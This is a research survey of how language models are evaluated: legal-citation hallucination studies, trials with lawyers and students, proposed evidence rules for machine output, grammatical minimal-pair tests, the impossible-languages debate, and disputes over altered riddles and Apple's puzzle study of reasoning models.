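The best-known test of this kind is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford. They asked research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, just over 200 legal questions. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents found by searching a legal database. The companies had promoted this method as a solution to hallucination. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports the study's main result as hallucination rates of 17% to 33%.

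Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong about the law or if it cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and answers without proper sources separately, as incomplete. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, also scored 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. More than two in five of its complete answers were therefore hallucinated.

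The companies disputed the results. The first version of the study, in 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's own tool, and Thomson Reuters objected that lawyers don't use Practical Law for general research into cases. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to the Westlaw product. Once they got access, they found that it had a higher hallucination rate than Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters also said that its internal tests, based on the questions its customers ask, showed about 90% accuracy. LexisNexis had promised only "hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer.

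The companies' stronger objection is that the test questions weren't typical. Magesh and colleagues deliberately included hard cases, such as questions with a false premise, so a law firm can't use their percentages to estimate how many of its everyday searches will go wrong. But in their tests, the tools did fail in ways the advertising had ruled out. Two years later, the Sixth Circuit cited the study in *Farris* as a reason to be careful even with products from trusted publishers.

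A 17% error rate is also hard to judge without knowing how often lawyers get the same questions wrong, and Magesh and colleagues did not test any lawyers. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, did test lawyers in October 2025, when it gave about 200 research questions to ChatGPT, three legal AI tools and a group of lawyers working without AI. The lawyers were accurate 71% of the time, ChatGPT 80%, and the legal tools between 78% and 81%. On a separate score for the quality of the cited sources, the legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%. An expert who cared only about accuracy would see no reason to pay for a legal database, but the better sources would justify the price for one who wanted to file the result in court.

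In an earlier Vals comparison, from February 2025, lawyers beat the AI tools at marking up contracts and researching company filings, while the best tools did better at answering questions about documents and summarising them. Neither comparison is a fair sample of the market, because companies could choose whether to take part. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were both missing from the October results. All the models Vals tested are also at least a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to how today's models would do against the same lawyers.

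### Trials with law students

Lawyers usually work with AI tools, so a law firm needs to know how well lawyers and the tool perform together. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found in an early trial that GPT-4 made law students considerably faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz and a larger group ran a second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), with 127 law students in their later years of study. The students did six typical junior-lawyer tasks, such as writing a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. They used no AI, OpenAI's o1-preview, or Vincent AI, a tool that searches a legal database. Both AI systems significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity, measured as quality points per minute, rose on five of the six tasks. The statistically significant gains ranged from 34% to 140% with o1-preview and from 38% to 115% with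 Vincent.

The two tools had different effects on accuracy. Students with o1-preview wrote deeper analysis, but some of their work contained hallucinations. Those with Vincent had about as many as students who used no AI. (People misstate cases too, which court records of AI errors make easy to forget.)

These results are compatible with those from the courts, because a tool can raise the average quality of students' memos and still occasionally produce a sentence that would get a lawyer fined. The trial measured average quality, with graders who took points off for a false citation, whereas in *Farris* the errors in a single appeal were enough for a lawyer to lose his fee and the case. How much time the tool would still save if a lawyer checked every citation probably depends on how well the lawyer already knows the cases.

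### How judges weigh technical evidence

Judges ask for error rates when a technical method is itself the evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which concerned whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears about it. It suggested asking whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Judges can weigh these factors as they see fit, so a method with an unknown error rate doesn't fail automatically.

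A judge may therefore punish a lawyer for one false quotation but ask a forensic analyst how often a test goes wrong. These approaches are more consistent than they seem. The judge can look up a quotation but often has no such way to check a forensic result, so the method's track record is the best evidence available.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which contains the reliability test for experts, clearly applies when an expert witness relies on an AI tool, but it is less clear what happens when there is no expert. Judge Jesse Furman's committee on evidence rules gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) includes another example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from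 testifying that, according to ChatGPT, the defendant did it.

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the same standards as expert testimony. In May 2026 the committee decided not to move it forward for the time being (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few saw no problem yet that needed a rule, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others said prosecutors were already using such evidence.

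Commenters also disagreed about how to prove that an AI system is reliable. Some wanted an expert to explain the system in every case. Others argued that unbiased validation tests could be enough, which would mean accepting a success rate without a known mechanism. The committee's new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would let judges rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances. That standard could be hard to meet for a large language model, because its makers can measure its accuracy far more easily than they can explain a particular answer.

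The rule may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put it more than three years away at the earliest. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

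### Whether citation accuracy measures legal reasoning

Defenders of the models object that a false citation is a failure of retrieval and shows little about legal reasoning. They argue that a brilliant advocate with a poor memory would also get case names wrong without a library. There is good evidence that strong legal reasoning can coexist with poor retrieval. The students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but more hallucinations. Charlotin told AFP, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that some lawyers who file hallucinated citations still win because they were right on the merits.

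*Fletcher* is nearly an example. The appeal concerned sanctions that a lower court had imposed on another lawyer at the same firm. One of the invented quotations in the reply brief was that due process requires notice and a chance to be heard before a court imposes sanctions. In January 2026, six weeks before it fined the brief's author, the Fifth Circuit threw out the original sanctions, partly on the similar ground that the lower court had not given the other lawyer enough opportunity to defend himself.

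Most lawyers would answer that legal reasoning consists largely of working out what the authorities say and how far they reach. The argument in *Farris* was that the court should reverse the increase because it had done so before on similar facts. But *Washington* went the other way, so the argument contains no sound reasoning to credit to the model. The lawyer's tool came from a publisher with one of the largest legal databases in the world, so lack of access to the case is unlikely to explain the error.

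Bar examiners routinely separate the two abilities, so the claim that nobody can is still too strong. The Multistate Performance Test, part of the bar exam in many American states, gives candidates a small library of cases and statutes and asks them to write a memo or brief from those alone. A model that did well on such a test but badly on open research would have a retrieval problem, which a better search tool might fix.

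The four kinds of citation failure also differ in how much they involve reasoning. Inventing a case is mostly a retrieval failure, and so is citing a case that a later court has overruled, at least when a citator would have flagged it. Misstating what a real case decided is a failure to understand it, and a law professor would mark it as bad reasoning. Magesh and colleagues found both kinds of error in the tools they studied. Sometimes the search returned the wrong documents, and sometimes the tool misread the right one.

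## Grammatical tests and the linguists' dispute

Linguists isolate knowledge of grammar by changing one feature of a sentence and leaving the rest alone. They need a test like this because fluent writing is weak evidence of that knowledge. A model could write fluently by sticking to familiar patterns, without having to judge whether an unfamiliar sentence is possible. People can make that judgment. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical English, although nobody would expect to hear it. Many linguists want to explain the knowledge that lets people make such judgments.

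Linguists' main tool for testing models is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect so that only one is acceptable, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". A model will prefer the second sentence if it makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, the singular "cabinet", or if it just favours common words, since "is" is more common than "are". Preferring the first sentence is therefore evidence that the model connects the verb to "keys".

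Researchers have built minimal pairs in more than a hundred languages, but native speakers don't always perceive the intended contrast. Human judges can remove the bad pairs, and language models would do it more cheaply. But using language models makes the test easier for other language models, as the title of *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) states. Presumably the models doing the checking remove some pairs that would have confused both them and the models being tested.

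### Probabilities and prompts

A tester can find out which sentence a model prefers by comparing probabilities or by asking. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" start with the same two words, so the probabilities of those words cancel when the sentences are compared. The comparison depends only on the probability the model assigns to "has" or "have" after "Every child", and to "studied" after that. The two sentences have to match this closely because a grammatical sentence can still have a tiny probability if it is about something unusual.

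Asking a model which sentence is better tests its ability to interpret the question and report a judgment, as well as its grammar. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared prompting with measuring sentence probabilities on 735 minimal pairs, using three OpenAI models and three versions of Google's Flan-T5. Measuring probabilities nearly always gave higher accuracy. Prompts worked better when they showed both sentences than when they asked about one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical rule.

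Prompts also introduce errors unrelated to grammar. Some models favour an answer because of its position, which is why *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) presents every pair in both orders. A model that always chose the first sentence would score 100% if the grammatical sentence always came first, but 50% if every pair appeared in both orders.

However, probabilities are not always available. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not release the probabilities they needed. The company also withdrew access to this data for another of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

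### One set of sentences, two verdicts

The best-known dispute over these methods began with Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. The researchers asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Half were, and the set covered eight phenomena, such as the order of adverbs and clauses nested inside other clauses. One of the incorrect sentences began "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman" and went on to describe the theft without giving "the athlete" a verb such as "won". The researchers asked each model about each sentence ten times, which produced 2,400 answers.

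The models were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they answered yes to 75% of the questions. The model text-davinci-003 said yes 89% of the time and was right 56% of the time, so it must have accepted about 95% of the good sentences and 84% of the bad ones. The models also contradicted themselves. On average, 1.8 of the ten answers about a sentence went against the majority, compared with about 3.8 for coin tosses. Eighty native speakers, who each judged the sentences for one phenomenon, were more consistent and much better at rejecting bad sentences. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

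Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, re-tested two of the models on the same material. They wrote a partner for each sentence to make a minimal pair and compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. Accuracy was at or near 100% on every phenomenon except the nested clauses, where people had also done badly, with 47% correct. The more improbable a sentence was under the model relative to its partner, the fewer people accepted it. The correlations were −0.74 and −0.67, which account for roughly half of the variation in acceptance between sentences.

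Some of the supposed human mistakes may not have been mistakes. Dentella and colleagues counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences of that type. Hu and colleagues think people really differ about whether such sentences are grammatical.

The two results are compatible because comparing the two sentences in a pair cancels out any general tendency to answer yes. Dentella and colleagues' result is the better guide for anyone who wants a proofreader, since a tool that approves 84% of ungrammatical sentences is useless for that job however much grammar its probabilities reflect. The probabilities deserve more weight on the question of whether a model can learn grammatical rules from text.

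Dentella and colleagues had anticipated the objection that their test was unsuitable for models, and replied that if defenders can dismiss any test that works for people, no result could count against the models. This is a fair worry about excuses made after a failure, but it doesn't apply to minimal pairs, which a model fails if it assigns the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability. Hu and colleagues also repeated the original test with the same instructions that the human participants had seen. The two older models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the humans, even by Dentella and colleagues' answer key.

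The gap between prompting and probabilities has mostly closed in newer models. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) reports that prompting can slightly outperform probabilities in large enough models, and can be more robust when a sentence is in a style the model wouldn't normally write. The 2023 advice to trust probabilities over prompts is therefore out of date for such models.

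In a small test of grammar correction, *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) reports that GPT-5 caught all 39 errors in 15 sentences. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each caught 38, and each gave a defensible answer for the remaining one. Even 39 out of 39 is compatible with a true detection rate of about 93%, and the test didn't include Dentella and colleagues' harder constructions. But models that couldn't recognise ungrammatical sentences would be very unlikely to get this result.

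The same test shows how a limit on answer length can make a model look ignorant. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, GPT-5 used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing for 15 of 20 sentences. With 4,096 tokens, it completed 19. In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir argued that extra time can't help a language model, so its errors always reflect its competence and never just its performance. That reasonably described the models Katzir tested, but it doesn't fit models that reason before they answer.

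### Impossible languages

In March 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". They hold that people are born with a universal grammar that limits which languages a child can acquire. A machine without such limits might use English perfectly without helping to explain why human languages are the way they are.

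The standard example of an impossible rule is one that depends on counting words. Moving the third word of "The dog will bark" to the front produces a correct question, "Will the dog bark?" The same rule would turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into "In the dog the corner will bark?" English speakers instead move the main clause's "will", wherever it comes in the sentence. Linguists have found rules based on such structure throughout the world's languages, but none that has to be stated by counting words.

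*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou et al., 2024) tested Chomsky's claim by altering a collection of English texts and training small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. Some versions scrambled the words of every sentence and others reversed them. The subtlest version changed "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" to "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". The S marks a singular verb and always comes four words after it. In the matching control language, the marker came right after the verb.

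The researchers trained five models on each language and measured their perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Every impossible language had a higher perplexity than its control. Random scrambling was by far the hardest to learn, while reversal and counting came close to English. In a separate test, the models predicted the markers better right after the verb than four words later. Kallini and colleagues think GPT-2 learns languages more easily when related words are close together, as they tend to be in human languages.

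Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the difficult languages were difficult for uninteresting reasons. A random scramble has no rule to learn. Another version used a different fixed scramble for each sentence length, so the model had to learn many word orders instead of one. The remaining languages were almost as easy as English, which Bowers and Mitchell say refutes the idea that models learn as people do.

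Hunter (2024) makes a more precise criticism in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. Kallini and colleagues' counting language differs from its control in two ways, because its marker follows a counting rule and is also further from the verb. Linguists expect a minimal pair to differ in only one way. GPT-2 may have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting. Hunter suggests comparing "He clean it with a big S red broom", where the marker is four words from the verb, with "He clean it S with a big red broom", where it follows the object. Both markers are separated from the verb, but only the second follows a rule based on structure, so a learner with human-like biases should find the second language easier.

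Larger models have since narrowed the gap. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same kinds of altered English. The table shows how much each change raised perplexity, as a percentage above the matching control.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scramble, different for every sentence | 84% | 92% | 39% |
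| Fixed scramble for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Every second token moved to the end | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Last part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb marker placed four words later | 33% | 13% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues consider their results closer to Chomsky's claim than to Kallini and colleagues' findings. But Llama and Qwen had already learned English before this training, so they may have learned to unscramble English rather than acquired a new language. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so it can hide poor predictions of a few of them. If one token in 50 were a verb marker, a 1.2% increase could mean that the model gave each marker about 45% less probability than in the control language.

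It is also unclear how people would do on the same test. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) emphasises instead the brain-imaging finding that impossible languages selectively inhibit a network involving Broca's area, a region important for language. Adults may therefore treat such languages as puzzles and solve them using other abilities. Chomsky's claim is about how children acquire a first language, and researchers cannot test it by raising a child on scrambled English.

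Kallini and colleagues showed that GPT-2 does not learn the languages they tried with "equal facility", but not that it has the limits Chomsky attributes to people. The later results make such limits look less likely in bigger models. A system that can learn both English and counting rules has a broader ability than one that can learn only English, so someone assessing what AI can do would hardly count the lack of such limits as a weakness.

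### Models that analyse language

A native speaker can know a language without being able to explain its grammar, which is the linguist's job. *Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023; February 2025 version) tests whether models can do that job. The researchers wrote 120 new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers, and three graduate students in linguistics graded the results.

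One set of problems used ambiguous sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted a woman expelled. The models had to draw a tree diagram of the sentence's structure for each meaning. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did this correctly for 63% of the sentences, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 managed at most 33%. Another task was to show where a word had moved from, such as "when" in "When do you think she will arrive?" On this task, o1-preview scored 93% and the others scored 20% to 27%.

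Another set consisted of 30 invented languages, each with 40 words and a hidden sound rule. In one, whose words included "affo", "amessi" and "hao", consonants such as f and s double between vowels. Llama's rule was that they double before any vowel, but the h in "hao" doesn't. GPT-4's rule depended on stress, which the word list didn't show. Only o1 gave the right rule. Across the 30 languages, o1 had a 63% success rate in identifying where the change happens, compared with less than 14% for each of the other models.

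More recent models have done well in competition with people. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five individual problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad before they were published. Contestants work out the rules of languages they have almost certainly never seen, such as Komnzo and Iquito, from a few examples. Members of the official jury graded the models' anonymised answers by the same criteria as the contestants' answers. Claude Opus 4.8 earned the equivalent of a gold medal. Two small systems, limited to a single modest chip and 30 minutes of running time, scored in the range of the bottom 5% of contestants.

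These results are strong evidence that frontier models can find rules in unfamiliar data and reason with them. They are weaker evidence about whether a model uses such rules when it writes ordinary English. It may have learned to draw tree diagrams from linguistics textbooks, just as a student can learn to parse a foreign language without speaking it. For the same reason, a model that draws a bad tree might still know the grammar.

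### Whether a model can be a theory of language

Much of the linguists' dispute would continue even if models passed all these tests. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi has argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's generative approach, which describes grammar as a system of rules in the mind. Hao (2025) quotes him as saying that "the success of large language models is a failure for generative theories". His reason is that the models succeed while going against almost all of the principles those theories adopted.

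Chomsky and Katzir reply that a system can predict language well without being a theory of how people know it. Fulton (2023), in *Language Models, Theory, and Tools*, repeats an astronomy comparison made by other critics of Piantadosi. The old Earth-centred model predicted the planets' movements well, while the Sun-centred theory "predicted worse, yet explained far more". Linguists want to know why no human language forms questions by moving the third word, and a model that could easily learn such a language doesn't explain why.

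The critics' other main argument is about how much data models need. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) points out that children learn to speak after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than large models are trained on. A model that learned English from that much text would show that English can be learned from it, but would leave open whether a child could learn from far less without innate help.

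Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, take a position between the two. They believe linguistic theory still gives the best account of what people know about their languages, and that models don't replace it. But they reject the common argument that models can't learn real grammar because they train on strings of words. Children also hear streams of sound rather than sentence diagrams. Futrell and Mahowald cite experiments on models' internal states as evidence that the models represent nested structure (the next section covers this kind of evidence).

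Their article answers 25 commentaries, including one in which Philip Resnik imagines aliens who learned to write human language by reading everything on Earth. Resnik sees no reason to expect the aliens' brains to work like ours, and compares the aliens and us to sharks and dolphins, which catch prey with different senses. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from studying a shark, because it would make them question what catching prey requires.

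Some linguists in Chomsky's tradition even see the models' success as evidence for their own theory. Chesi (2025) argues that it strongly supports several key ideas of generative linguistics, since the successful models depend on particular assumptions about architecture. Futrell and Mahowald accept that models might have learned the structures that generative linguists describe, and say this would be a striking victory for the theory. But they don't think success alone shows this, because the models come from a different tradition, which studies meaning through the patterns in which words occur.

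Piantadosi and Chesi draw opposite conclusions from the same success, which suggests that they don't disagree about the models' ability. Two other disputes are about ability. Dentella and colleagues doubted in 2023 that models could reject ungrammatical sentences, and the performance of newer models has largely resolved those doubts. How easily models learn impossible languages is still partly open, because of Hunter's objection and the lack of comparable data from children. Katzir's claim that models are poor theories of human language concerns explanation, so a higher score on minimal pairs would not refute it.

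Piantadosi argues from what the models can do to how language should be explained, and only part of that argument holds. The models are good evidence against the claim that no statistical learner could acquire complex grammar from text, but much weaker evidence about how children acquire it. A small model that learned from as much speech as a child hears, and made the same mistakes along the way, would be better evidence about children than a frontier model with a perfect score.

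## Altered puzzles and evidence from inside the network

Cognitive scientists want to know how a system gets its answers as well as whether they are right. A right answer can come from a general method, a shortcut or memory, and researchers can't distinguish these using only familiar questions. The three give different results on new questions. For example, a child who has only memorised a list of sums can't work out 36 + 59 if it isn't on the list, while one who has learned to add can.

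The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives examples of both problems in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. In 2018, researchers described a neural network that very accurately distinguished malignant skin lesions from benign ones. But it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions beside one. A clinic that measured every lesion would presumably have had many false alarms. Her example of memory is GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

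### Controls for shortcuts and memory

Researchers can change a problem's surface but keep its structure, in which case a solver with a general method should still succeed. They can also change the structure but keep the surface, as linguists do with minimal pairs, and see whether the answer changes too. In both cases, they should test people on the same problems under the same conditions, because the altered version may simply be harder.

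Changing the surface can be as simple as adding an irrelevant fact. In one of Mitchell's examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with additions like this.

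The best-known dispute of this kind is about analogies between strings of letters. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on such problems. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then tried them with the alphabet in a different order. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all became much less accurate, while people did about as well as before, according to Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. Lewis and Mitchell concluded in 2024 that the models' skill was less general than people's. Webb and colleagues replied the next year that the models had been failing at counting through the unfamiliar alphabet rather than at the analogy, since models did better when they could run code to handle such steps.

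The best models have since overtaken that result. Long and colleagues gave each of five newer models 1,200 problems in a scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, got 99% right when the letters in a sequence were neighbours in the new alphabet and 97% in a harder version, where they were two places apart. GLM-5.3 fell from 59% to 30%. People in an earlier study scored 52% on the harder version. Qwen3.8-27B got 63% right overall on that version, but only 3% on problems that involved repairing a faulty sequence. The study used only one scrambled alphabet, so GPT-5.4's score doesn't show that it would do as well with any other.

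In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) kept the surface of riddles but changed their structure. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days, and rides out on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models answered 30 riddles and 30 altered versions ten times each, and 100 people answered six questions each. The models got 85% of the riddles right but only 51% of the altered versions, while people got 51% and 81%.

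The researchers then tested whether the models had memorised the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence of recall, because a model that was just better at riddles should have done better on both versions.

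However, the conditions were unequal, because people had no time limit and none of the models used extended reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 91% of all the questions right, so a language model can avoid this error even without extended reasoning. Expecting a trick in a question such as "What do you call a fly with wings?" is also reasonable. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this expectation may be statistically rational, but reply that a flexible reasoner would check whether each question contains a trick.

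Extra reasoning does seem to help on other altered tasks. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested models' judgments about cause and effect under eight conditions, including abstract wording and irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments hardly changed, and many other models became more stable when they reasoned step by step.

### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple that included several of the researchers behind the kiwi problem tested models that write out their working at length before they answer (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. A simulator checked every move, so a model could not get credit for a plausible explanation.

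| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | About 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | Mostly from 3 pairs |
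| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Depends on the arrangement | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and did the same with two DeepSeek models. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model scored zero on large ones.

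Two other findings suggested that difficulty alone didn't explain the collapse. The reasoning models wrote out more of their working as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same puzzle size when they were given the solution algorithm and only had to carry out the steps.

Performance also varied between puzzles in ways that had little to do with length. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models may have seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

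Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, welcomed the study in his Communications of the ACM article *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. He conceded that many people fail with eight disks, but replied that this is why we invented computers.

### Which objections succeed

The most quoted reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with a great deal of help from Claude Opus. One of its objections is plainly right. Shojaee and colleagues had tested River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which are impossible to solve, and counted every answer as a failure. They removed those puzzles from the revised version of their paper, but pointed out that accuracy had mostly collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

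*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so every actor always stays with their own agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. With three seats, the solver has to find one of very few sequences of crossings that work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

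Lawsen's objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped everything above 12 disks. But eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop early. One model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

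That could explain why an answer breaks off, but not why it contains an illegal move. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that no Tower of Hanoi answer reached the 30,000-token limit.

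Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the 15-disk version, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, although Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. The models evidently knew a working procedure, but they may have memorized it, because the program is a textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools for this reason, comparing them to software that does a student's integrals in an exam.

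A better explanation of the collapse is that small mistakes add up. Suppose a model follows the right procedure and gets each move right 99.73% of the time. It would solve the Tower of Hanoi 92% of the time with five disks, 71% with seven, 50% with eight, 25% with nine and 6% with ten. The model's reasoning is no worse with ten disks than with five, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves it can get wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea on a version with the disks relabelled at random, so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed, following the curve that accumulating errors would produce.

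Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out one version of this explanation. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely one. It still collapsed at eight disks. But a model can make mistakes even without randomness. Stronger evidence against a constant error rate is that Claude made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with 12. Slips over a long solution also can't explain much of the failure on River Crossing, where models failed on a puzzle of 11 moves.

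Shojaee and colleagues were therefore right that accuracy collapses, but the collapse alone doesn't show that the models lack a general method. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) infer this lack from a collapse more explicitly. They expected a model that follows an algorithm to get worse gradually and one that relies on rough patterns to fail suddenly. Yet they also give the formula behind the percentages above, under which a model that follows a correct algorithm but occasionally slips will also fail suddenly as disks are added.

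In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) left the Tower of Hanoi out of their benchmark because they think such puzzles mostly test bookkeeping. They instead gave 24 models short problems in formal logic, and a program checked each step of the proofs. The best models often had a sound strategy but carried it out badly. Models also made inferences in their proofs that they rejected as faulty when shown them separately, so they had some grasp of the rules they had broken.

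Newer models' accuracy still collapses on harder puzzles when they can't use tools. Utsho and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, and found that accuracy was high on easy versions but often fell by more than half beyond some level of difficulty. Those models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the exact difficulty levels are probably out of date.

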